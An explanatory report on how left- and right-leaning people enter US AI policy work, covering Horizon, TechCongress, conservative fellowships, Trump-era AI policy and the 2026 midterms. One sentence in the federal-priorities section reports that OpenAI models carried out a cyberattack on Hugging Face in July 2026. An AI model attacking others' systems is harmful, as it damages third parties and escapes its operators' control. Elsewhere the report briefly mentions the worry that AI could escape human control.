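# Political balance among people who work on AI risk policy in the United States

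## How people enter American AI policy, and what changed after 2024

The artificial intelligence (AI) safety field consists of the researchers, funders, advocates and policy staff who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as its use in making weapons or a loss of human control over it. In the United States, the field grew out of left-leaning communities. Many policy jobs in Washington, including nearly all senior ones, go to people one of the two parties knows and trusts. A Republican administration has run the executive branch since January 2025. People in and around the field disagree about how much this imbalance matters and what, if anything, to do about it.

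### Who makes AI policy in Washington

Each of the 535 voting members of Congress runs a personal office. The law allows a House member up to 18 permanent aides, who must cover every subject that comes to a vote, so AI usually falls to one legislative assistant who may also handle broadband and trade. Senators have larger staffs but the same problem. An aide in that position rarely has time to learn much about machine learning and will often welcome someone who already knows the subject.

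Committee staff have more time and more power. They draft most of the serious legislation, organise the hearings and run investigations. The commerce, science, judiciary and armed services committees each have jurisdiction over parts of AI policy, which has no committee of its own. Nearly every committee aide works for either the majority or the minority side. The majority party's chair sets the agenda, and in the House the majority by custom gets about two thirds of the staff budget. When control of a chamber changes, the majority's staff jobs go to the other party.

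The great majority of the executive branch workforce, about two million civilians, are career officials. They are hired through a merit system and stay when the president changes. They include the scientists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) who test AI models and the Commerce Department staff who administer export controls on advanced chips. Above them are around 4,000 political appointees, about 1,300 of whom need Senate confirmation. The president's team chooses these appointees, and they normally leave with the president, though some later return. Michael Kratsios, for example, worked on technology in Donald Trump's first White House and came back in 2025 to direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

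Winning an election does not by itself give a faction the staff and allies it needs to shape policy. In December 2024, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and his co-host, Dean Ball, discussed this with Jon Askonas, a politics professor with good Republican connections, in *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*. Ball asked how much influence the technology investors and founders who had backed Trump would have. Askonas expected them to do well inside the White House, which was already hiring people they knew. He thought they would be less effective in the agencies, and even less so in Congress, because they had yet to find allies and build what he called the underlying apparatus. He also thought they were badly underestimating how specialised the work was. This was only a forecast, but it came from someone who wished the newcomers well, and it distinguished between having staff and having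 access to the president.

Think tanks supply some of that apparatus. They are research organisations, mostly charities funded by donations, whose staff publish reports, brief aides and suggest wording for bills. Many have a recognisable political leaning. They also give people policy jobs while their party is out of power. When Ball put that question to Askonas, Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University. In April 2025 Ball joined the White House science office, where he helped draft the administration's AI plan. That August he left for the Foundation for American Innovation, the conservative-leaning think tank where Askonas is a senior fellow.

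### Fellowships and outside money

People with technical knowledge but no party connections can also enter through fellowships. These are temporary posts, usually of a year or two, in which fellows work in a government office or a think tank and learn policy work. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a fellowship for scientists in Congress since 1973, and scientific societies pay for many of its congressional fellows. TechCongress runs a similar programme for technologists. The best-known programme in AI belongs to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving.

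Typically the programme selects applicants, gives them some training and introduces them to possible hosts. The host office interviews them and decides whom to take. The fellow then does that office's work under its supervision, while the programme or its donors pay the stipend. Congressional ethics rules allow this if the programme serves mainly to educate the fellow and gives the sponsor no undue advantage. Agencies have a separate route under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and qualifying nonprofits lend their employees to the government. The two sides negotiate how much of the salary each pays.

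Fellowships, training courses, grants and personal contacts make up the policy pipeline, the means by which people reach policy jobs. An office that hosts a fellow gets skilled help at little or no cost, and the fellow gets contacts and an extended chance to show they deserve a permanent job. There is more dispute about whether the donor who funds the fellowship gets a government that understands the subject better or, on a more suspicious view, friendly people inside the offices that will write the rules. The formal arrangement is the same in either case, so arguments about fellowships quickly turn into arguments about the politics of the fellows and their funders.

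### The AI safety field and effective altruism

Much of the field's early money and many of its early staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini, 2026) traces EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective, comparing causes by lives saved or good done per dollar.

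On this reasoning, if a sufficiently advanced AI system might escape human control and kill everyone (an "existential risk"), even a small reduction in that probability could be worth more than almost any other use of the same money. Nolan and Forlini describe how many adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, believing that AI could greatly benefit humanity but could also destroy it. Others went into research, grant-making or policy. The field now also includes many people with no tie to EA, and the two names are not interchangeable, though opponents often use them that way.

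In late 2024 Askonas told Lee that the people most worried about AI safety tended to come from outside Washington, to have little political influence and not to make policy themselves. He said existential risk was "not very compelling" there as a reason to act. He recalled a meeting connected with the Gladstone report, a study of catastrophic AI risk for the State Department, at which fairly senior civil servants were more sceptical of safety arguments than some of the technical experts. This is one man's memory of one meeting, and he was pleased by what he heard. Still, the field was new to Washington and the sceptics he described were career officials, which suggests that its trouble there at the time was not only with Republicans.

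### Ideology, party membership and host office

Discussions of political balance tend to conflate a person's ideology, their party, and the party of the office where they work.

Ideology, in the sense of convictions about matters such as the size of the state, religion or the family, is a poor guide to anyone's view of AI. In the same conversation, Ball pointed out that people in and around the Republican coalition already disagreed widely about AI. The investor Marc Andreessen seemed to oppose practically any regulation of the technology, while Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri seemed to want aggressive federal rules. Elon Musk had supported SB 1047, a California bill to regulate large AI models, although Askonas observed that this could be read as a way to hamper rivals in California while Musk built his own AI company in Texas. Conservatives who favour fast, lightly regulated AI (the tech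 right) and those who distrust the companies building it (the populist right) both vote Republican.

People join a party by registering with it, but in the Washington area registration is a noisy signal of someone's politics. Virginia, where many staff live, does not register voters by party. In the District of Columbia, the Democratic primary normally decides who holds local office, so a resident may register as a Democrat just to vote in it. A hiring manager can learn more from donations and past campaign work, but many technical people have neither.

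The party of the host office is the easiest of these facts to find and the easiest to misread. A fellow who is a Democrat can be placed with a Republican senator. If a programme placed half its fellows in Republican offices and half in Democratic ones, that would be good evidence that both parties found its fellows useful, but it would not show how many of them were conservatives or whether a Republican White House would ever appoint one. Career officials are also hard to classify, because they work under whichever party holds the presidency and may vote for the other.

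### Federal priorities from 2023 to the autumn of 2026

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the safe development and use of AI. It required companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. That week the administration also announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST. This was a high point for the AI safety field, but a fragile one, because the next president could cancel the order without Congress, just as Biden had issued it.

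Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the goal and directed officials to review actions taken under the old order. In February Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration released its AI Action Plan in July. The plan's main aims were lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports of American AI, but it also called for testing powerful models for national security dangers and for research into how to understand and control them. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to propose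 a federal law that would override them, an approach known as preemption.

Most of this fits what Askonas had expected. He had said that an official like Vance would name China as the chief AI threat, followed by censorship, the effects on the economy, and perhaps a few more before "AI safety". His other main forecast was less accurate. He expected ever tighter limits on what China could buy, because David Sacks, an investor, had been chosen as AI "czar" and China hawks had been chosen for other posts. But in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than it could previously export there. Knowing who holds these posts evidently helps predict policy, but the president can overrule them.

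Trump issued a fuller order on AI only in June 2026, more than 16 months after he revoked Biden's, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In July, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was worth its drawbacks. Trump responded on 14 September, writing that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, that the only guardrail the technology needed was a strong and smart president, and that efforts to limit AI were a conspiracy that pleased only China. Meanwhile, officials in his administration were attacking effective altruism by name.

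The tone softened within weeks. On 29 September Trump said that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office and came from Andreessen's investment firm. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. All four are political appointees, so anyone hoping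 to influence the force from inside would first have to get through party hiring.

Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" in an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which Reuters reported on 9 November in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). According to a Chinese summary of that story, 凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026), the interviewer had asked whether the United States should accept the dangers of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump replied that the dangers were manageable and that he would work with Democrats on safeguards, so long as regulation did not leave the country a distant second. It was unclear what kind of safeguards he had in mind. He had also worried about China in September, when he was calling the whole subject a hoax, and that worry is probably a better guide to what he would sign than his change of tone.

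### Who will control Congress in January 2027

By the time Reuters reported that interview, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the 3 November election. As of 4 December, they had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races still uncalled (Chantelle Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). In the Senate, where Republicans had held a 53–47 majority, Democrats gained nine seats (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). Their caucus will have 56 members, including two independents (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

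From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees in both chambers and hire the majority staff. They will be able to open investigations, and NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era* (2026) points out that Trump's cabinet nominees will need at least a handful of Democratic votes. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, and Trump told an interviewer before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" before eventually making deals. Any substantial federal law on AI in the next two years will almost certainly need some Republican senators' votes and a Republican president's signature. Republicans will control the agencies, and the 4,000 or so appointed posts at the top of them,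 until January 2029.

The political situation is now easier for a left-leaning field than it was in 2025. Connections with Democrats will help much more on congressional committees than they did then, but no more than before in the White House.

### Four views of the imbalance

Some people think the field should supply nonpartisan experts who can work for either party. Others think conservatives should train their own AI experts, so that a Republican administration has people with policy expertise ready to take government jobs. Some think AI safety can take a side in party politics openly and without apology. And some critics regard the field's efforts to recruit on the right as a way of using conservatives to disguise a programme that left-leaning donors designed and pay for.

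## The view that nonpartisan experts should serve both parties

The case for nonpartisan experts begins with the fact that Congress and the agencies write rules for technologies that few of their staff have worked on. Members of both parties have asked for help. If experts will work for either party, Republicans and Democrats can learn about AI from equally competent advisers, and neither party has much reason to treat AI risk as the other's cause. Experts with ties to both parties also stay useful when power changes hands, as it will in Congress in January 2027 after the Democrats' victories in the November midterms.

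Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded and runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, not least so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them (Brendan Bordelon, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023). Programmes like his, he said, would then no longer be necessary. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he described a gap between technical and policy cultures, which helps explain why an office cannot expect good applicants just by advertising for a machine learning engineer.

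There is decent evidence that both parties want nonpartisan experts. Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, gave two examples in his *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021). Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, had used a defence bill to create a technology fellowship modelled on TechCongress's. In the House, the Democrat Steny Hoyer and the Republican Kevin McCarthy had proposed a digital service for Congress, which a team of TechCongress fellows piloted. Moore was asking for more of the experts his own organisation supplies, but these legislators had also made an effort to get them.

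### From application to placement at Horizon

Most of the argument about this view concerns Horizon. Applications for its 2027 fellowship closed on 30 August 2026. Horizon's notice in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) invites experts in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, including students and recent graduates. According to Opportunity Desk (2026), new fellows can keep an existing job from January to March while they take a remote, part-time course on how the federal government works and on practical skills such as memo writing. They then look for a host and start work by the summer.

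Horizon fellows decide which agencies, congressional offices and think tanks to approach. Horizon pays their salary and benefits for one or two years, and the host directs their work. Rutgers University lists salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, so an office may get a fairly senior specialist for free. Horizon's main power is choosing whom to admit, because fellows and hosts make most of the decisions after that.

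The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job notice early in 2026 that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, and was training and placing another 35 that year, its largest cohort so far. It has also added lighter programmes, including the Career Accelerator, which began in April 2025 and offers mentoring, help with applications and grants of up to $100,000. According to Horizon's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, the accelerator's second cohort had 45 participants, and it aims to reach 100 to 150 people a year.

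Horizon's short policy workshop in Washington had 42 participants in 2025. La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) lists places where some of them now work or have affiliations, including the White House science office and two conservative think tanks, the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute. So people who go through Horizon can evidently find a place under a Republican administration. It is unclear how many of the 42 did so, or whether they already had good conservative connections when they arrived.

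Horizon also runs a programme called the AI Policy Leadership Network with two think tanks, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the centrist Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which works mainly on defence and foreign policy. The Foundation for American Innovation co-hosted a reception for Horizon's workshop in 2025 and runs its own eight-week course for conservative policy professionals, the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*. CNAS (2026) described the 26 people it chose for its own national security fellowship as a bipartisan group.

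A joint programme gives Horizon the public support of a conservative institution, which placements alone cannot. It does less to separate Horizon from its first funder, Open Philanthropy. Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy had also given CNAS several grants to study the dangers of advanced AI.

### TechCongress's equal-placement rule

TechCongress grew out of Moore's years as an aide to a Democratic House member. As technology questions came up, he found himself "increasingly underwater", as he put it in *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The programme has placed about 140 technologists in Congress. One of them, Victoria Houed, applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House.

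TechCongress sets out its rules for staying independent in its *About Us*. It serves Republican and Democratic offices equally and says it has placed equal numbers of fellows with each in recent years. It takes no corporate money and caps each funder's share of its budget at 25%. Funders have no say over who becomes a fellow, how fellows train or where they work. The organisation takes no policy positions and avoids candidates with narrow agendas.

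TechCongress (2026) repeated the equal-placement promise for its latest cohort. *Where They're Serving* (TechCongress, 2026) lists 15 fellows, eight of whom went to Democratic members or committee staff and six to Republican ones. The last joined the House Appropriations Committee, but the list doesn't say which party's staff. If that fellow works for the Republican majority, the split is eight to seven, the most even possible with 15 fellows.

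Who becomes a fellow depends more on recruitment than on placement, and TechCongress has made some effort to reach candidates on the right. It advertised its next fellowship through America's Future (2026), a network for young conservatives and libertarians.

### Complaints about Horizon's funders and fellows

Horizon first attracted wide attention in October 2023, when Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy had in effect created it and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. Fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was then proposing that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI.

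Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, computer scientists whom Bordelon interviewed, thought Open Philanthropy's network was drawing Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that existing AI already caused, such as bias and loss of privacy. Raji also feared that licensing would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Their complaints were not about help for Democrats.

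Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft bills on subjects where their backers might gain. He said the AI industry was putting its own people into Congress to write rules about AI, which he called "a conflict of interest."

Stretton seems to have used "industry" to mean Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy answered that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and Moskovitz said any profit from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. Those answers weaken the suggestion that anyone was acting for financial gain. But Open Philanthropy openly had a policy interest,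 and under Stretton's rule that would be enough.

Conservative outlets covered the same funding for different reasons. In 2023 the Daily Caller News Foundation stressed that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. In autumn 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* turned to export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. It also quoted Stretton, but the quotation came from what he told Bordelon two years earlier, so his charge is older than it appears in the article.

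The Examiner's evidence came from three offices. One fellow had supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow while his staff and those of Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had any part in the bill.

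This is weak evidence of a donor's influence. The Examiner itself noted that national security hawks want export controls for their own reasons. A Republican who takes a hard line on China might well have written the same bill without a fellow. The Examiner also cited someone close to Horizon as saying that some fellows are sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

Horizon told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and that host organisations direct the fellows' work. Zwetsloot had said in 2023 that Horizon neither screened applicants for belief in long-term AI risk nor steered fellows to particular offices. Heinrich's office likewise said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee, then under Republican control, said its fellow followed the committee's own priorities.

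One document is in some tension with the claim about screening. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", although it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This preference was about subject matter and dates from the fellowship's first year. But people with that interest came largely from left-leaning communities, so the preference could have made the fellows lean left without anyone asking how they voted.

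### Whether balance between offices answers the critics

The balance between host offices is a good answer to the claim that Horizon works for the Democrats. By the Examiner's own count, more of Horizon's congressional fellows were with Republicans than with Democrats. A Republican senator can refuse a fellow or keep one from working on AI at all. Young's office said that its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy.

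Many Republicans accept a free expert, which is only weak evidence that they trust the program providing one. Stronger evidence is an office later hiring the fellow out of its own budget. TechCongress counts 35 former fellows who have become full-time congressional staff, including Connor Sandagata, who now covers AI and export controls for Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican. The Examiner reported that many Horizon fellows also get permanent job offers from their hosts or elsewhere in government.

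Placing fellows with both parties doesn't resolve a complaint about who funds and selects them, because hosts can choose only among people Horizon has already admitted. If 90 out of 100 fellows shared their funder's view of AI and 45 of them went to each party, the offices would be balanced, but both parties would hear the same view. Someone who distrusts the funder would consider influence in both parties worse than influence in one, and the Examiner's most striking example was a Republican's office.

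TechCongress's experience supports the same conclusion. The programme has the stricter placement rule, yet *TechCongress Foundation*, a profile on the conservative watchdog site InfluenceWatch, dwells on Moore's career with the Democratic congressman Henry Waxman, the training he organised for Democratic staff and the programme's left-of-centre early backers. Such critics may never be satisfied, but their objections are to the founder and the donors, and the party of the host office is not evidence about either.

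Horizon does not screen for ideology, but that does little to ensure political balance. If its qualified applicants lean left, its fellows will too, to roughly the same degree. Supervision by the host office is a stronger safeguard, since a senator can reject any advice. But offices want fellows because nobody else there knows the subject, so it is hard for a supervisor to notice what a fellow has left out.

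TechCongress's limit on funders comes closer to answering the complaint, and Horizon would probably have exceeded it in 2023. That year Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, gave Horizon $11.8 million, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. If the money was for a single year, Horizon would have needed a budget of about $47 million for the donation to be only a quarter of it. Grantable, citing tax filings, lists Horizon's total assets in 2024 as $20 million.

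Horizon's largest grants on record for 2024 were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and then recommends where it should go. The filings list the sponsor but not the donor, so they don't show whether Horizon still depends on Moskovitz.

A cap on each funder would still let four like-minded donors pay for everything. The programmes are also financially linked. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records $240,000 in grants from Horizon to TechCongress.

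Stretton's remedy would go too far for anyone who accepts the original case for fellowships, because it would stop donors who care about AI policy from paying for fellows who work on it, and few other donors are likely to step in. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suggested a more modest remedy to Bordelon, "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". That would let hosts judge the funder for themselves, and Horizon could go further by giving conservatives a real say in whom it admits. But disclosure has become riskier since 2023. Nolan and Forlini reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". A fellow who names an EA-linked donor may now lose a Republican host.

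## The view that conservatives should train their own AI experts

Supporters of this view doubt that a nonpartisan programme can get many people into the most important jobs in a Republican administration, even if it splits its fellows evenly between the parties. They argue that Republican officials who cannot judge a technical claim have to decide whether to trust the person making it, and will tend to trust someone who shares their commitments. Outsiders can learn conservative vocabulary, but someone will eventually check their donations and former employers. Supporters therefore want conservative institutions to train actual conservatives to explain AI to Republicans.

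### AE Studio's meetings with Republicans

AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), offers some first-hand evidence for this. In November 2024 it published *Making a conservative case for alignment*, which describes several months of talks with members of the House AI task force, senior congressional aides and think tank researchers. Its staff reported a good deal of interest in the dangers of very advanced AI "when we approached as authentically in-group".

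AE Studio started with basics, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a model, then gave examples of poor security at leading AI companies and of Chinese theft of intellectual property. It didn't ask for specific policies until listeners had absorbed this. By then, it wrote, people were suggesting measures themselves, including more money for the AI Safety Institute. AE Studio concluded that lawmakers needed to hear from more "genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)" and warned others against "feigning allegiance".

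AE Studio was describing its own advocacy. It named no lawmakers, didn't say how many meetings it held, and admitted to being fairly new to policy. It also had an interest in the outcome, because it was pitching a very large public programme of unconventional alignment research, which is the kind of work it does. In a footnote, it explained that its staff had at first been reluctant to lobby for the programme for that reason. The account also doesn't show whether Republicans were responding to the speaker or to the message. A nonpartisan scientist with the same patience might have done as well. AE Studio's experience is decent evidence that Republicans will listen to concerns about AI, but much weaker evidence that they will listen only to conservatives.

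Later evidence gives some support to the idea that imitation gets found out, although nobody can count the imitators who went unnoticed. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced the origins of Humans First, an AI campaign aimed at Trump's supporters, to effective altruists. Exposure has also become more damaging now that the administration attacks effective altruism by name.

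### The Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship

The Foundation for American Innovation, which began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, runs the most developed training programme for conservatives. Its first fellowship, in the summer of 2025, lasted six weeks. The fellowship now lasts eight weeks, and the second and third cohorts had 20 fellows each.

The Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship mainly looks for people who already work in policy and teaches them about technology without asking them to leave their jobs, whereas Horizon's mostly helps people who know about technology get policy jobs. The Foundation invites congressional aides, executive branch officials and think tank staff, along with technology professionals who want to move into policy and a few exceptional people at the start of their careers. Fellows don't need a technical background.

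Fellows meet once a week on Capitol Hill for 90 minutes, over lunch or in the evening, and spend another half hour to an hour preparing. They must also attend a retreat, which for the winter 2027 cohort will be over a weekend in February. Each fellow writes a short policy memo or does a similar project with help from a mentor. The foundation pays for meals and the retreat and offers a $1,500 stipend, though government employees may need permission from their ethics office to accept it.

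The course begins with an overview of AI and then covers national security, energy, competition with China over chips, the labour market, and "Safety & Family", a topic on the effects on children and family life. Loss of control over AI is not a listed topic, though it could come up under several of them. The speakers include Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir; Alexei Bulazel, who runs cyber policy at the National Security Council; and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an innovation think tank.

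At two to three hours a week, this comes to 16 to 24 hours, plus the retreat. That is enough to help an aide ask better questions and notice a bad answer, but not enough to teach someone to evaluate a model or draft a technical standard. A Republican office would still need to find specialists for that work.

The fellowship does reach people in the federal government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* lists 38 fellows from the first two cohorts with their employers. Fifteen worked in Congress, including aides to Senators Josh Hawley, Eric Schmitt and Cynthia Lummis and three people at the Senate Commerce Committee, one of them its general counsel. At least five more worked in the executive branch. Many probably had these jobs before they applied, so the list is better evidence of the fellowship's reach than of its effect on anyone's career.

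### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The foundation was still using the name Conservative AI Policy Fellowship in July 2026, but had changed it to the Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship by the time it recruited for winter 2027. The eligibility rules still include the word "conservative" and, if anything, have become narrower. The foundation welcomed applicants from "the broader policy world" in its summer notice, but from "across the conservative policy landscape" in its winter one.

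The foundation does not explain the new name on its fellowship page, but Trump is the likely reason. On 22 September he ordered officials to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents, according to Walker (2026), *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. Researchers normally use that term only for systems far more capable than any human. The fellowship's subjects have hardly changed. The foundation has mostly replaced "AI" with "SI", and Sam Hammond, who leads its work on the subject, is now Director of Super Intelligence.

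Few others have adopted the president's term for AI, "super intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, corrected a reporter in November who said "AI" while asking about a nationwide halt to flights. But *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that by the end of that month practically nobody outside the president's circle was using the term, and even Fox News presenters still said "AI".

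A change of name is weak evidence of shared commitments, because any outsider could copy it. It does suggest how much a conservative institution will do to stay on good terms with this White House. It may also put the programme at a disadvantage later if the next Republican president prefers another word.

### The America First Policy Institute

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which veterans of Trump's first administration founded in 2021, is closer to the president. The Daily Herald described it as a "holding house" for his top officials while he was out of power. The institute started an AI team in October 2025. *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) lists the members' careers, which give a good idea of the background that Republican officials trust.

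The team's first chair, Chris Stewart, had represented Utah in Congress for more than a decade. Its campaign director, Shea Throckmorton, had worked on two winning Senate campaigns in Tennessee, and had also worked for Senator Bill Hagerty and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Yusuf Mahmood, the policy director, had been a law clerk for Senator Todd Young and had worked part-time on AI policy at the research organisation RAND. Dean Ball joined soon after leaving the White House. Throckmorton took the Foundation for American Innovation's eight-week course the following winter, after building a career in Republican politics. An AI specialist would need much longer than that to gain similar political experience.

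In November 2025 the America First Policy Institute (2025) announced a three-year, $10 million initiative called "Winning the AI Race", which it described as the conservative movement's most significant investment in AI policy. The money is for work on innovation and jobs, the protection of children and workers, national security, and the government's use of AI. The institute's *America First AI Agenda* rejects acceleration without guardrails as "blind optimism".

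### The Alliance for a Better Future

The third effort grew out of a legislative fight over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In the summer of 2025 a small group of conservatives used the messaging app Signal to organise against the ban, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. One of them was Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank that is sceptical of free-market economics. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, he called conservative AI policy a "shallow pool" that had barely existed until recently and now had room for "at least a couple dozen of us".

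The group met again that September and agreed to oppose federal preemption of state laws unless Congress passed strong protections. Littlejohn and others then worked with Tim Estes, an AI entrepreneur and campaigner for children's online safety, to set up a permanent organisation with an "authentically conservative vision for tech policy". The organisation, the Alliance for a Better Future, launched on 23 March 2026, led by Janet Kelly, who had been Virginia's health secretary under Republican governor Glenn Youngkin.

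Littlejohn chairs the policy council of the Alliance for a Better Future. The Alliance said in *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) that the council represented nine organisations, including the Institute for Family Studies, the American Principles Project and the Heritage Foundation. Axios also named Heritage in *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. But the Daily Signal, which Heritage used to publish, corrected its own story, *Pro-Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids From AI Threats* (2026), to say that Heritage was not a member.

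The Alliance lobbies and advertises but does not run courses. Still, people who learn about AI policy need somewhere to use what they know, and social conservatives interested in the subject had few such places before 2025.

### Who pays

The three organisations have said little about who funds this work. The Foundation for American Innovation names no sponsor on the fellowship's page. The America First Policy Institute did not name one when it announced its $10 million initiative, and it does not disclose its donors. According to Wikipedia's article *America First Policy Institute*, it has received $1 million from Trump's Save America political action committee and had revenue of $27.3 million in 2023. Spread over three years, the AI initiative would cost about an eighth of that revenue annually. The Alliance said it would spend at least $10 million in 2026 but did not say where the money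 would come from. Littlejohn credited American Compass with supporting his own work on the project.

Less is known about the donors behind these efforts than about Horizon's early funding, which reporters could trace because Open Philanthropy published its grants. David Skaggs's proposal that fellowships should fully disclose their backing applies just as well to conservative ones. A Republican office that trusts the institution may care less about its donors and ask fewer questions, but it still matters who they are.

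### Whether separate training deepens division

If Republican and Democratic aides learn about AI from different teachers, they may come to disagree about facts as well as values. For example, testing should determine whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and it would be bad for both parties if an aide's answer became a sign of party loyalty.

Defenders can point to programmes that mix the two sides. The AI Policy Leadership Network, which the foundation runs with Horizon and CNAS, has almost 40 members from Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry. They attend private dinners in Washington and have travelled together to San Francisco to meet AI developers. Hammond, from the foundation's team, also mentors researchers through MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists the development and "rapid placement" of conservative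 and centre-right talent among the researchers' possible projects.

Ideas from conservative institutions can also gain support from both parties. In its *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation reported that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had released a draft AI bill structured like one of Ball's proposals, though think tanks have an incentive to claim credit for legislation.

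Littlejohn attributed the defeat of the state-law ban to a coalition that crossed party lines. That is true, but senators agreed less than the 99–1 vote suggests. By the time of the vote the ban was clearly going to fail, and even Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter, voted to remove it.

A better reply is that without its courses, most of the foundation's fellows would probably have had no AI training at all, rather than training alongside Democrats. They would have relied on lobbyists or on whatever their colleagues believed. Separate courses could still do harm if they taught people to distrust the other side's experts, but there is little sign of that in the foundation's curriculum.

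### Whether conservative experts will support AI safety policy

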